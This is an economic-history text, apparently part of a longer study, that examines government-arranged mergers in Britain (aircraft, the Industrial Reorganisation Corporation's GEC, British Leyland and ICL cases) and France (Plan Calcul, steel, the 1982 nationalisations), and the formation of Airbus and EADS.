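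Carr complained that the firms merged too little. The separate names and divisions support him, and so does Stewart's early prediction that the "synthetic" new industry would not hold together. But closer integration would not have saved TSR-2 if its main problem was the cost of developing an aircraft that only the RAF had agreed to buy.

The choice of projects probably mattered more. Hayward says that the RAF and the defence ministry tended to ignore exports when they wrote their requirements, while the French gave more weight to what other countries might buy. TSR-2 was a clear case. The ministry wanted it to do everything the Canberra bomber had done, and more, and the RAF rejected a supersonic version of Blackburn's existing Buccaneer. Hayward also mentions a supersonic version of the Hunter fighter, which Britain cancelled although it might have sold abroad. Merging the manufacturers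 did not correct these choices, because the customer had made them. The mergers may even have made such choices harder to avoid, since Stewart feared that no new design could now make progress without the ministry's approval.

Plowden's explanation, that the home market was too small however the industry was structured, fits the cost of TSR-2 well. Hayward also thinks TSR-2 was cancelled mainly because of the small market and rising development costs. But France and Sweden had small markets too, and he says the French pulled ahead in fighters and the Swedes built some very effective aircraft. Even after the cuts Mulley expected, Britain's aircraft industry would have employed about twice as many people as France's. A small market therefore made expensive, specialised aircraft unaffordable, but not cheaper ones that could be exported.

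International projects could enlarge the market without merging the companies. BAC worked with Breguet of France on the Jaguar attack aircraft, and with German, Italian and Dutch firms on what became the Tornado. The partners eventually built almost 1,000 Tornados, according to BAE Systems' *British Aircraft Corporation*, compared with the 50 TSR-2s in Mulley's estimate. Governments insisted on sharing out the work, often inefficiently, but Hayward judges the projects a success on balance, mainly because they kept the British military aircraft industry alive.

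### The limits of a single case

The British records show how the mergers came about. A minister planned to use contracts to combine firms, a ministry made merging a condition of the TSR-2 contract, and the firms merged soon afterwards. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as that a government needs a law to reorganise an industry, or that larger, merged firms will stop depending on state money. Jones had hoped for that independence in 1957, but in 1966 Mulley said that the government was expected to provide virtually all the finance for major new aircraft, civil as well as military.

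It is much harder to learn from one case how much difference the mergers made. They coincided with deep cuts in military orders, rising development costs and stronger American competition, and a change of government followed within five years. Any of these could have reduced profits or ended projects even without the mergers. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in what was blamed. Mulley wanted to blame the Conservatives for the industry's condition, and Carr wanted to blame the cancellations.

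Handley Page was a large firm that refused to merge, but it is a poor guide to how the whole industry would have fared without the merger policy. The government withheld aid from it for years after the reorganisation, so its record shows what could happen to a firm that defied the policy.

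## Case history: Britain's Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, 1966 to 1971

The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation (IRC) was a public body that arranged mergers in British industry between 1966 and 1971. The Labour government created it to bring about mergers across manufacturing, as Conservative ministers had done in the aircraft industry. Hansard records that Michael Stewart, the minister for economic affairs, reminded the Conservatives of the aircraft mergers when he presented the IRC bill.

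Merchant banks already arranged many mergers. But the government argued in its white paper, quoted in Hansard (1966), that they could generally act only when a client asked, so some useful mergers never happened. The IRC was supposed to initiate such mergers, though it had no power to force them. It could use up to £150 million to lend, buy shares or guarantee loans, and it planned to sell its investments in time and reuse the money.

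Businessmen ran the IRC, which had a staff of about 30. Its first chairman, Sir Frank Kearton, also headed the textile company Courtaulds. According to *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019), ministers kept the IRC at a distance so that nobody could accuse them of nationalising firms by the back door. When a member of parliament asked why the IRC had backed one merger, a minister replied that the IRC made such decisions itself and that it was not for the government to give the IRC's reasons (Hansard's *English Electric and Elliott Automation*). The IRC had a part in more than 50 mergers, according to Grace's Guide, an online industrial history.

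### From study to merger

The electrical industry shows how the IRC worked. In January 1967 officials at the Department of Economic Affairs, which oversaw the IRC, studied the makers of heavy electrical equipment. They found that output per worker in one large branch had risen by only 8 percent in five years, compared with 29 percent across engineering and electrical goods. About 15 firms made large transformers, and 40 to 50 made smaller ones.

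The officials wanted to regroup the industry product by product, so that each firm would have a speciality. They knew that merging whole companies would be simpler, but thought it would leave the merged firms with too many unrelated products. Gandy and Edwards's *Enterprise vs Product Logic* uses the IRC's files to show that the IRC nevertheless merged whole companies. It looked for the firm with the best managers, encouraged that firm to buy the others, and helped with money if necessary.

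The IRC also dealt with the competition authorities. The Board of Trade, a government department, could refer a large merger to the Monopolies Commission for investigation. Stewart had promised that the IRC would consult the board early and drop any merger that the board thought it should refer. In practice, IRC staff used these talks to secure clearance. The board referred none of the three large mergers described below, so the commission never examined the case for them. When a member of parliament asked why the board had not referred the car merger, a minister answered only that the government welcomed it "as being in the national interest" (Hansard (1968)).

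### GEC, AEI and English Electric

The General Electric Company (GEC), which is not the American firm of that name, was smaller than its British rival Associated Electrical Industries (AEI) but much more profitable, earning 18.7 percent on its capital in 1966 compared with AEI's 6.1 percent. The IRC credited GEC's managing director, Arnold Weinstock, who had introduced strict financial controls. An IRC staff member wrote "GEC has Weinstock" in an internal memo.

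The takeover was the IRC's idea. Its managing director, Ronald Grierson, approached Weinstock, who replied in April 1967 that he was reluctant but saw the national benefits. The IRC paid a merchant bank, Hill Samuel, to do the preliminary work, and GEC later hired the same bank to make the bid.

AEI resisted and proposed instead to combine its telephone business with STC, a British subsidiary of the American company ITT, and to merge its turbine and transformer businesses with those of other British firms. This was close to the product-by-product regrouping that officials had first wanted. But the IRC's board heard that the plan covered only 20 to 25 percent of AEI's business, and the Ministry of Technology disliked STC's American ownership. GEC raised its offer to 73 shillings and sixpence (£3.68) a share, payable in GEC shares, and AEI's shareholders accepted in November 1967.

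GEC did not need a loan from the IRC. Instead, the IRC's chairman persuaded a Scottish electricity board to pay GEC £7 million that the board had withheld because of problems with two nuclear reactors. In return, the IRC guaranteed up to £250,000 of any further repair costs.

The next case was English Electric, which the IRC had lent £15 million in 1967 to take over Elliott Automation, an electronics firm in financial trouble. About six months later, IRC staff visited the division that was absorbing Elliott and reported that it suffered from "rotten management". In August 1968 Plessey, a telecommunications manufacturer, bid £285 million for English Electric. Plessey wanted the electronics business and planned to sell the heavy electrical and aircraft interests to Hawker Siddeley.

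IRC staff preferred GEC because they calculated that 70 percent of its products overlapped with English Electric's. Gandy and Edwards found that the staff had decided by 2 September, the day before their final meeting with Plessey. The staff also removed a manufacturer's criticism of Weinstock from a report for the board, but left in the manufacturer's disapproval of Plessey's bid. GEC and English Electric announced their merger on 6 September. The combined company had 228,000 workers and annual sales of £898 million.

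Weinstock abolished the subsidiaries' boards and made the head of each business answer directly to him. Thirteen large businesses overlapped substantially, and he began to close factories, not always the weakest ones. He closed AEI's telephone exchange factory at Woolwich in London soon after it was modernised. An IRC official expected him to close the London transformer factory, the most efficient of the group, because the others were in areas of high unemployment.

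The government had wanted more exports, but Weinstock wanted profits. He closed English Electric's export office in Japan and rejected a $12 million order from Central America because the margin was too small. Anthony Crosland, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, wrote that if GEC's exports fell substantially, Weinstock and his colleagues had "consistently lied to us". In 1969 a GEC manager told the IRC that the company was effectively 180 medium-sized firms.

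GEC remained a major company until the 1990s, when it sold its main businesses and bought telecommunications firms, which lost much of their value when the technology boom ended. GEC adopted that strategy so long after the mergers that it is weak evidence of whether the IRC was right to back them.

### British Leyland

British Motor Holdings (BMH) made Austin, Morris and Jaguar cars. Leyland was a smaller but profitable truck maker that had bought the car makers Triumph and Rover. The government worried about American control of the car industry, because Ford and General Motors already had British factories and Chrysler was buying Rootes. By 1967 BMH's losses were growing. According to EBSCO's *British Leyland Motor Corporation Is Formed*, the IRC thought only Leyland's head, Sir Donald Stokes, could revive BMH.

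Honest John's *Leyland/BMC talks* (1968), a timeline on a classic-car website, reports that Kearton told BMH executive Joe Edwards that Leyland would launch a takeover bid the next day unless Edwards agreed to merge. The companies announced the merger on 17 January 1968. Shareholders in each received one share in the new company for every share they held, and the IRC lent £25 million. Commercial Motor's *British giants merge* (1968) put the new company's annual sales at about £800 million and its workforce at 200,000. The loan was about 3 percent of sales, so the threat of a hostile bid may have mattered more.

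BMH's chairman, Sir George Harriman, was to chair the new company. But in February his resignation became a condition of the merger, and Stokes told BMH's negotiators that Kearton had been the first to demand it (Honest John's *BMC/Leyland merger* (1968)).

Stokes had no plans for large closures. "I am not a shut-down man", he told Charles and Jones (1968) in *Sir Donald charts the route*. He saw no saving in dropping current models that competed with each other, and planned to simplify the range only as new models replaced them. He said reports of heavy job losses were exaggerated. Nearly three years later, the company still had 70 factories and thousands of different piece rates, according to Tony Benn, the former technology minister.

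The company could still repay £20 million of its IRC loans in June 1972 (Dver (1972), *BLMC repay £20m of loan*), but three years later it needed a rescue. A government inquiry under Sir Don Ryder found that its organisation had serious defects and its managing director had an impossible workload (Honest John's *Leyland Report is indictment of private enterprise* (1975)). Ryder's team proposed investing £2,800 million over seven years, including expected inflation, half of it from outside the company (Hansard (1975)). By October 1975 the government owned 95 percent of the shares.

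A parliamentary committee criticised Ryder's team for assuming that large sums of public money would be available. The committee thought the team was prejudiced from the start because it knew the government would not let the company fail (Honest John's *MP's savage Ryder report* (1975)). The government's unwillingness to let the company fail was a soft budget constraint, and the merger had contributed to it by putting most of the British-owned car industry into one company.

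The company remained weak under public ownership. In 1980 consultants for a trade union called it the smallest and weakest full-range vehicle maker in the world, and recommended a merger or partnership with a foreign manufacturer (Macintyre 1980, *BL needs merger to survive, report says*). The company's last direct successor, MG Rover, ceased to be an independent company in the 2000s.

### International Computers Limited

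The Ministry of Technology arranged the computer merger itself. Benn said in Hansard (1968) that the IRC was unsuitable because most of the money was for research. The ministry wanted to combine International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) with English Electric's computer business, but the two firms' machines were incompatible. Talks made little progress until 1967, when engineers from both companies agreed they could design a new range of computers that would run work from either firm's old range.

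The merger created International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968. The government provided £13.5 million in research grants over four years and bought £3.5 million of shares, which gave it 10.5 percent of the company. ICT's former shareholders received 53.5 percent, and English Electric and Plessey had 18 percent each, for which Plessey paid £18 million. The full research grant depended on ICL increasing its own research spending. The government could appoint a director but did not intend to manage the company (Hansard (1968)).

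ICL was still small. Benn told parliament that it was one-twentieth the size of the American company IBM. ICL also had to keep making and servicing both old ranges while it developed the new one, so the merger could not end the duplication quickly.

Between 1972 and 1979, ICL's annual sales more than quadrupled, to £624 million, and its profit grew from £3 million to £45 million, although high inflation accounts for part of this. The government then sold its shares, by then held through the National Enterprise Board, at a profit of £24 million. Within about 18 months, ICL was losing money. In 1981 the government guaranteed up to £200 million of bank loans for two years, on top of £70 million that the banks lent at their own risk (Hansard (1981)). About 20 government departments used ICL's equipment, so its failure would have disrupted their work.

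New managers cut costs and made large redundancies. ICL later passed to the Japanese company Fujitsu, which kept its services business.

### Why the results differed

GEC had the most convincing record as a buyer. Weinstock had already made one electrical company more profitable, and the companies he bought made many of the same products as GEC. Stokes also had a good record, but mainly in trucks, and he was taking on a larger company that made cars for the mass market. The merger that formed ICL had no comparable buyer. ICT was the more successful partner, but it had needed public money in 1965, and English Electric's computers had sold badly.

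Merging BMH and Leyland also offered smaller gains than British Leyland's size suggested. The two companies' trucks were largely complementary, and some of the overlap in cars was within each company. Leyland already owned both Triumph and Rover, and BMH's main car business came from a 1952 merger between the makers of Austin and Morris. Each could have dealt with its own duplication without the merger. ICL's two computer ranges did the same job, but customers who depended on one could not easily move to the other.

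All three companies' managers could legally close factories, but only Weinstock did so quickly and on a large scale. The IRC could not order closures or make him export. It had chosen him for his financial discipline, which he also applied to unprofitable foreign orders. GEC therefore did well as a business but less well as the exporter the government had wanted.

Three cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. GEC also had steady public customers, such as the Post Office and the electricity boards, whereas British Leyland had to sell to private motorists.

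### Judgments of the IRC

The Independent later described ICL, British Leyland and the ball-bearing company RHP as commercial disasters for many years, and GEC as the exception. That is hard to reconcile with ICL's growth in the 1970s. Gandy and Edwards are more critical of the GEC mergers, because they think the IRC cared about size and managers and ignored products. They make a strong case that the IRC did not give AEI and Plessey a fair hearing. It is less clear whether the rival plans would have worked, since nobody tried them.

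In 1971 Christopher Tugendhat, a Conservative member of parliament, attacked the preference for large companies (Hansard (1971)). He quoted an estimate that even moderate integration between two companies required about 10,000 major decisions. He also pointed to Germany, where the Allies had broken up the chemical company IG Farben after the war and three successful companies had taken its place.

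Benn replied to such criticism by arguing that, without the mergers, the British-owned car industry would have faced a disaster and weak electrical firms would have cut even more jobs. BMH's losses before 1968 support him, because they show the merger did not cause all of British Leyland's problems. But Leyland had just reported its second-highest profit, and might have done better alone.

Others blamed labour relations. Stokes said in 1968 that the company could beat all its competitors if it could stop the sporadic strikes. Strikes therefore predated the merger, but the merger gave one group of managers many more disputes to handle. The economic historian Nick Crafts blames both industrial relations and weak management for Britain's wider industrial decline.

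In ICL's defence, its chairman cited inflation, high interest rates and above all the rapid rise in the real exchange rate, and a Labour spokesman added IBM's price cuts from 1979. The timing fits these explanations, since ICL's profit fell sharply in the second half of its 1980 financial year after years of growth. But critics also said that ICL made too many products, a problem that dated back to the merger.

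### Abolition

The Conservatives won the 1970 election after promising to change the IRC drastically. The industry secretary, John Davies, told parliament in January 1971 that British companies needed to absorb the mergers of the 1960s more than they needed new ones. He also thought it wrong to give selected firms cheap loans during a general credit squeeze, and wanted to avoid spending that could reach £40 million a year. He and Tugendhat objected that the IRC could spend public money without parliament's prior approval.

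Davies had considered keeping the IRC as an adviser without funds, but everyone he consulted thought it would be ineffective. He then looked for private money to support it and found none. The government therefore abolished the IRC and took over its investments, worth £120 million to £130 million.

Benn called the decision ideological, and noted that France had recently copied the IRC and Italy was about to. The same bill ended the government's powers to fund new industrial schemes under the Industrial Expansion Act, which had been used to fund the ICL merger. In 1972 the Conservatives passed an Industry Act with wider powers, and in 1981 another Conservative government used it to rescue ICL.

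## Case history: France's national champions, 1966 to 1986

While Britain's IRC was arranging mergers one at a time, France was writing a national plan for its whole economy. According to the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the Fifth Plan for 1966 to 1970 aimed to make French industry competitive and so preserve the country's independence. The six members of the Common Market expected to remove the last customs barriers between them by 1970, and French industry was behind its neighbours. Time's *France* reported that in 1965 the country made only half as many cars as West Germany, and 19.5 million tonnes of steel to Germany's 36 million.

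President Charles de Gaulle also feared that giant American companies would turn France into an economic colony. *Time* reported that his government kept urging French firms to merge to get closer to the size of their American rivals. On the left, *La course aux concentrations est engagée* (Malterre, 1966) blamed the mergers on the Common Market and argued that stronger companies were forcing rival trade unions to work together.

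### A computer champion

Two events in the mid-1960s made computers an urgent matter for France. The United States refused to license the export of powerful computers that the French atomic energy authority wanted for its hydrogen bomb programme. Then, in 1964, the American company General Electric bought a controlling share of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker. Bull's sales had grown from $7 million in 1952 to $69 million in 1962, but its managers were not ready for the cost and complexity of making computers, according to Time. The finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had called for "a purely French solution".

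In July 1966, de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. The plan created the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) from smaller firms, including one that had installed about 170 computers since 1955. According to Bull's company history, it also set up firms to make peripherals and semiconductors, and a public research institute. But CII did not include Bull, which was by then under American control, and CII made one of its early large machines under licence from an American design.

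The government did not want CII to become an arsenal, a supplier that depends on state money and orders. *Plan Calcul* (2022), which draws on the programme's archives, finds that it became one anyway, with the state as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and client.

Many large French organisations avoided CII's machines if they could. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* describes how the government made the civilian air traffic controllers switch from IBM to CII's incompatible systems. The three largest commercial banks never bought a CII computer. Regional universities accepted CII's less powerful machines. The atomic energy authority, the target of the American embargo that had helped to start the Plan Calcul, insisted on the fastest machines available, whoever made them.

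In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, which was to sell a common range of large computers. In *Checkup Time III*, the columnist Herb Grosch wrote that Siemens dominated the venture and that CII had absorbed hundreds of millions of dollars in public money.

In May 1975 the industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, announced that CII would instead merge with Honeywell-Bull, as Bull was called after the American company Honeywell took over General Electric's computer business. D'Ornano argued that CII would have been the junior partner in a full merger with Siemens and Philips. He also said that a computer maker needed at least 10 percent of the world market to finance its investments, partly because customers usually rented their machines. By his count the new group would have 11 percent, more than even a fully merged European industry could reach. That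 figure presumably includes Honeywell's own sales, since the French company was much too small to reach it otherwise.

A committee of the Sénat listed what the merger would cost the state:

| Item | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Honeywell-Bull shares | 125 |
| Operating subsidy over four years | 1,200 |
| CII's accounts until the merger took effect | 765 |
| Completing CII's large computers | 250 |
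| Total | 2,340 |

The public sector would also order computers worth 4,000 million francs. If it ordered less than planned, the state would pay the company 55 percent of the shortfall to cover its fixed costs, so the contract itself included a soft budget constraint.

Observers disagreed about who had taken over whom. Time called the deal the second American takeover of a French computer firm, while Grosch wrote that CII had bought control of Honeywell-Bull. Grosch was formally right, since the French side held 53 percent. But a joint committee would advise both companies on their products, and the company with the larger sales would have the majority on it.

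The senators suspected that the terms favoured Honeywell. They thought that CII had failed because it could not sell its machines, and blamed the officials who had advised the government. They still supported the spending because Honeywell-Bull had an excellent sales network. The merger did not bring lasting profits. Blin, Chamant and colleagues (1985), in *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle des entreprises publiques*, report a profit of 180 million francs in 1980, followed by four years of losses.

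The state took over Bull in 1982, and by the end of 1992 the company had received 13.5 billion francs in capital from the state and France Telecom, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. In The Christian Science Monitor's *France Tries to Save Groupe Bull*, Georges Grundberg, a Bull vice-president, defended such support, arguing that markets were too short-sighted to be left in charge of technologies the whole economy depended on. Tech Monitor replied, in effect, that politicians and civil servants had believed they could run a computer company better than any industrialist. Grundberg's argument explains why a government might pay for research that investors would not, but it is less convincing for a company whose main weakness, according to the senators, had been sales.

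### Steel

By the 1970s, mergers had left France with two large steel groups, Usinor and Sacilor. Both had borrowed heavily to build new plants, and demand fell after 1974. The state took control of them in 1978, when they could no longer service their debts, and completed the nationalisation in 1981.

Their losses then grew every year, from 3.3 billion francs in 1980 to 15.5 billion in 1984. Blin and colleagues calculate that steel received about 40 percent of the capital the state put into its industrial groups between 1982 and 1985. Electronics, which the government called a priority, received 18 percent. In 1983 the government told most of its groups to break even by 1985, but exempted steel. At first it also chose to have Usinor and Sacilor set up joint subsidiaries rather than merge them.

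The earlier mergers did not cause the fall in demand, and steelmakers elsewhere in Europe were also losing money. But the mergers had concentrated the industry's debts in two companies that whole regions depended on for jobs, so no government could easily let either fail. The state also could not rescue them with orders, as it had tried with CII, because most of their customers were private firms that could buy steel elsewhere.

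### Telephones and nuclear power

The state had much more power over the telephone industry, where it was almost the only customer. The economist Élie Cohen calls the French approach "high-tech Colbertism", after Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert, who promoted manufacturing. In testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 13* (2018), he describes the Compagnie Générale d'Électricité (CGE) as the model's prototype. A public laboratory did research that CGE could use in its telephone equipment. The state telephone administration then bought the equipment for a national programme of new lines, and advanced CGE money for its work. Cohen considers the early results a tremendous success, because France caught up in telephones and, by similar means, in railways.

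But this success is weak evidence for merging rivals, because France did much of its catching up while it still had two large domestic suppliers. The telephone administration had always refused to depend on a single supplier, and Thomson, another electronics group, had entered the telephone business in 1976.

Nuclear power is a better test of a single champion. In 1975 the government stopped supporting one of two competing reactor designs. This left Framatome, which made the other, as practically the only supplier of reactors to the state electricity company. The American company Westinghouse owned 45 percent of Framatome and licensed technology to it, so the government asked Westinghouse to sell a 30 percent stake in Framatome to the atomic energy authority. The Sénat committee approved of the choice of design but worried that Westinghouse might gain access to French research in return.

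The sociologist Pierre Veltz, who testified alongside Cohen, said the French model had worked well in energy and in aviation, where the state-owned Aérospatiale was a partner in Airbus. The inquiry's chairman was less satisfied and brought up the later collapse of the nuclear group Areva.

Champions seem to have done better where the state was the main customer, but large public orders were not enough, since CII had them too. A telephone administration or an electricity company could choose one technology for the whole country and keep it for years. Computer users each chose for themselves, and those who already had IBM machines would have had to convert their work to an incompatible system to switch. Another difference is that in nuclear power France started with a licensed American design and gradually bought out its partner, whereas the Plan Calcul tried to build an alternative to the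 market leader.

### The nationalisations of 1982

François Mitterrand, a Socialist, became president in 1981. A law of 11 February 1982 nationalised five industrial groups: CGE, Thomson, the glassmaker Saint-Gobain, the aluminium producer Péchiney and the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc. Through separate deals, the state also acquired Bull, 51 percent of the defence and electronics company Matra, and CGCT, a telephone manufacturer formerly owned by the American company ITT. The state also nationalised 36 banks and two other financial institutions, according to Baylor University's *France*.

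By July 1985 the state had spent 15 billion francs, about $1.7 billion at the average 1984 exchange rate, on compensating the former owners. It had paid many of them in bonds that it still had to redeem, so the final cost would be higher.

Mitterrand wanted the groups to create jobs, invest and do more research, but also promised that their managers would be fully independent. Each group signed a contract with the state that was supposed to reconcile these goals with its managers' independence. Blin and colleagues found no penalty for either side if it broke its promises, and no link between the capital a group received and the quality of its investment plans.

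The government then made each group the national champion in one industry. Péchiney returned to aluminium and handed its special steels and chemicals to other state companies. Blin and colleagues, critics of nationalisation from a chamber that had opposed it, accepted that having a common owner had made these transfers easier. Péchiney had wanted to shed these businesses when it was private, but its former chairman said the government had not given it the support it needed.

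Saint-Gobain lost more from the same policy. It had invested in both Bull and the Italian computer maker Olivetti, and hoped to build a European computer group around them. The government made Saint-Gobain withdraw and paid 29 francs each for Bull shares that had cost the company 58. Olivetti turned to the American company AT&T instead.

### Thomson's telephones go to CGE

Thomson was losing money and needed to give up a large business. CGE wanted Thomson's telephone division. CGE's chairman, Georges Pébereau, argued that both companies would end up as junior partners if they made separate foreign alliances. CGE took charge of the division in September 1983.

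Blin and colleagues think that CGE itself pushed this merger through. The telephone administration feared that a single supplier could dictate terms, but because CGE now belonged to the state, it could present its own strategy as the national interest. Nationalisation therefore gave the company more influence over the government, although it was supposed to do the opposite.

The division's ownership structure hid much of its cost. The state held 48 percent, Thomson held 40 percent, and CGE, which managed the division, held only 12 percent. In 1984 the division lost 492 million francs, and a subsidiary in which the state had also taken a stake lost another 374 million. Thomson recorded only 180 million of these losses. Under the old structure it would have recorded about 680 million, and its loss for the year would have been about 535 million francs instead of 35 million.

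Foreign orders for French telephone exchanges fell 39 percent, from 2,704 million francs in 1983 to 1,643 million in 1984. Blin and colleagues blame the merger, which disrupted two sales networks and left customers unsure which products would survive. One bad year cannot prove this, since large export contracts come irregularly. They also argue that the merged business had fewer possible partners because Thomson and CGE had different allies and rivals abroad, and that foreign companies were forming alliances with each other while the French were busy combining their own.

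### What the accounts showed

Blin and colleagues give the combined results of twelve state industrial groups, in millions of francs. The third column covers Renault and two chemical companies that the state already owned.

| Year | Seven groups acquired in 1982 | Usinor and Sacilor | Older state groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | +663 | −3,261 | +1,011 | −1,587 |
| 1981 | −2,444 | −7,138 | −2,215 | −11,797 |
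| 1982 | −9,282 | −8,341 | −3,061 | −20,684 |
| 1983 | −1,915 | −11,066 | −4,590 | −17,571 |
| 1984 | +2,068 | −15,539 | −13,469 | −26,940 |

The seven groups seem to have recovered quickly, and four of them made a profit in 1984. But new managers had reason to charge as many old losses as possible to 1982, which made the later improvement look larger. Some losses also moved elsewhere. Péchiney had given up more than a quarter of its sales, including most of its loss-making business. The oil company Elf's chemical subsidiary took over much of this business and lost about 1.3 billion francs in 1983.

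The world economy helped too. The chairmen of Péchiney and Rhône-Poulenc attributed 60 percent of their companies' recovery to it, and profits at the three largest German chemical companies rose by between 49 and 73 percent in 1984 without nationalisation. State capital helped less, though Thomson calculated that it saved the company 152 million francs in interest that year.

Mergers do not explain every loss. Renault lost 12.6 billion francs in 1984, but the state had owned it since the 1940s, and it was not a product of the champions policy. Its 1983 contract with the state set targets for investment and market share but contained nothing about breaking even.

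### Why the state sold

The right won the parliamentary election of March 1986, and the new prime minister, Jacques Chirac, began to privatise the groups. Blin and colleagues had set out much of the case for privatisation the year before. Between 1982 and 1985 the state had promised its industrial groups almost 50 billion francs in capital, but each year's contribution was smaller than the previous year's losses. Legal restrictions made it hard for the groups to sell subsidiaries. And once the government began to judge the groups by their profits in 1983, the purpose of public ownership was no longer clear.

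According to the senators, supporters of nationalisation answered that there was no reason to sell a state company that made money, and that nobody would want to buy one that lost money. This is a good argument against a hasty sale, but it does not explain why the state should own a profitable company that behaves like a private one.

Cohen attributes the decline of the French model more to the loss of state orders, subsidies and public research than to who owned the companies. The great programmes had met their targets, so the state had fewer telephone lines and railways left to order. International and European rules later banned many once-routine subsidies. CGE had been able to work in many industries because public laboratories did much of the research. When it had to pay for that research itself, it could not keep up in all of them, and it eventually split into one company for telecommunications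 and another for power stations and trains.

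## Case history: Airbus and EADS

The French state could choose which telephone exchanges its own network used, but it could not make foreign airlines buy French aircraft. In 1970 Boeing built 60 percent of the world's large passenger aircraft, Douglas 26 percent, and all European makers together 13 percent, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. France, West Germany and Britain responded by developing an airliner together. Their manufacturers remained separate companies for three more decades, and most merged only after the aircraft were selling well.

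### Three governments and one aircraft

In September 1967 the three governments signed a memorandum of understanding to develop the A300, a twin-engine wide-body airliner. France and Britain were each to do 37.5 percent of the work and West Germany 25 percent, according to Airbus' *Trouble and strife*. Sud-Aviation of France led the project, and Britain's Hawker Siddeley designed the wings. The German manufacturers had set up a joint company, Deutsche Airbus, a few weeks earlier so that they could take part.

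Britain withdrew in 1969. Rookes, in *Perfidious Albion?*, traces the decision mainly to Rolls-Royce, which was to make the engines. The company had also won a contract to supply engines for Lockheed's TriStar, and its engineers spent more time on those. Roger Béteille, who managed the Airbus project, then learned that two Rolls-Royce engines for an A300 would cost more than three for a TriStar. When the partners reduced the aircraft from 300 seats to 250, the British government lost its main industrial reason to stay. It was also short of money and could not get out of its treaty with France to build Concorde, and BAC, which wanted support for its own design, opposed Airbus.

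Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and kept making the wings. The companies had not merged, so Britain could leave the project without breaking up a company.

France and West Germany signed a new agreement in May 1969, and in December 1970 the manufacturers founded Airbus Industrie. They used a French legal form, the economic interest grouping, which lets independent companies run a joint business without pooling their assets. By 1972 the French and German partners each held 47.9 percent and the Spanish company CASA held 4.2 percent, according to *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*. British Aerospace joined in January 1979 with a 20 percent share. Hayward notes that in 1978 the British government had preferred links with Boeing or McDonnell Douglas.

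### Work-sharing and launch aid

Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft and coordinated the engineering, while the partners did most of the design and manufacturing. For the A300, France made the cockpit and the lower centre of the fuselage, West Germany made most of the rest of the fuselage, Spain made the horizontal tail, and a Dutch company made the flaps (Airways' *12/18/1970*).

Each partner was both an owner and a supplier of Airbus Industrie. A partner gained from charging a high price for its sections, while all the partners shared any loss on the finished aircraft. Each kept its own accounts and did not have to show the others its costs, so nobody could easily tell whether an aircraft made money or which partner was inefficient.

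The governments paid for development through launch aid. Suppose a government lends €1 billion and collects €4 million for each aircraft delivered. After 250 deliveries it has its money back, without interest. If Airbus delivers only 100, the government loses €600 million and Airbus owes nothing more. The real contracts varied, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel described all those it examined as unsecured loans at below-market interest, with repayments that came late in the schedule and depended on sales (Leeham News' *Panel Report Answers to the WTO Dispute's Key Questions About Airbus Subsidies* (2010)). Airlines pay for aircraft in dollars, so West Germany also protected the German partner in Airbus against a weak dollar. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, estimated that this guarantee cost about 240 million marks in 1990 alone.

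Airbus needed patient owners because the A300 sold slowly at first. By November 1974, six months after the aircraft entered service, Airbus had only 19 firm orders. Its breakthrough came in 1978, when the US carrier Eastern Airlines ordered 23 after trying several on loan.

### From partnership to company

By 1997 the American industry had consolidated and Boeing had bought McDonnell Douglas. In *Question écrite n° 5182*, the French deputy Warsmann counted six makers of civil aircraft and six of combat aircraft in Europe, and put Europe's share of the world aerospace market at 29 percent, against 58 percent for America. In December 1997 the French, German and British leaders asked their aerospace companies to produce, by the end of March 1998, a plan for combining.

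In their report of 27 March, the companies backed a single European aerospace and defence company but did not settle who would own it or on what terms. British Aerospace and Germany's DASA, which owned Deutsche Airbus, were both reluctant to merge with Aérospatiale while the French state owned it. They negotiated with each other instead, but in January 1999 British Aerospace chose to buy GEC's defence electronics business, Marconi Electronic Systems. The purchase created BAE Systems, a larger British defence company with more business in the United States. The British government had called for a single European company but had offered no money or orders to encourage one.

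DASA then turned to Aérospatiale, which the French government had partly privatised and merged with Matra, a private defence company. In July 2000 DASA, the merged French company and CASA formed the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS). EADS owned 80 percent of Airbus, and BAE Systems kept the other 20 percent until 2006.

The French and German sides had equal power in EADS. The French state and the Lagardère group together held about 30 percent of the shares, as did DASA's parent, DaimlerChrysler. EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each role. Neither country would have accepted a merger that put the other in charge, but sharing power encouraged managers to look to their own governments for support.

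### The A380 wiring failure

In 2001 the partners transferred their airliner factories and design offices to a single Airbus company. But the former national units kept many of their own methods, which caused trouble with the A380, a double-deck airliner with about 500 kilometres of wiring.

Engineers in Hamburg designed the fuselage wiring with an older version of the software Catia than their colleagues in Toulouse used. The two versions could not exchange all their data, so a change at one site did not always reach the model at the other. When the German fuselage sections arrived in Toulouse for final assembly, many of the cables did not fit. Workers had to remove and refit them by hand, while engineers redesigned the wiring for later aircraft.

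In 2005, Airbus announced a delay of about six months. It added six or seven months in June 2006 and another year that October, which put deliveries about two years behind the original schedule. EADS expected the delays to reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion between 2006 and 2010. The French co-chief executive of EADS and the German head of Airbus resigned.

A common owner could have made both sites use the same software, but six years after the merger nobody had done so. The divided leadership is less clearly to blame. Boeing had one chief executive and no need to balance two nations, yet its 787 was more than three years late, largely because of problems with outsourced work. Airbus might therefore have had serious delays under a single chief executive too.

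In 2007, EADS replaced its two chairmen and two chief executives with one of each. The governments still had a say in large decisions, and in 2012 a plan to merge with BAE Systems failed, mainly because the German government opposed it. New rules in 2013 ended the main shareholders' pact and their right to choose directors. France and Germany agreed to hold no more than 12 percent of the shares each, and the board gained a majority of independent members. The states kept special rights over sensitive defence work. The factories also stayed where they were, so the work-sharing created under political control continued after that control ended.

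### Four measures of success

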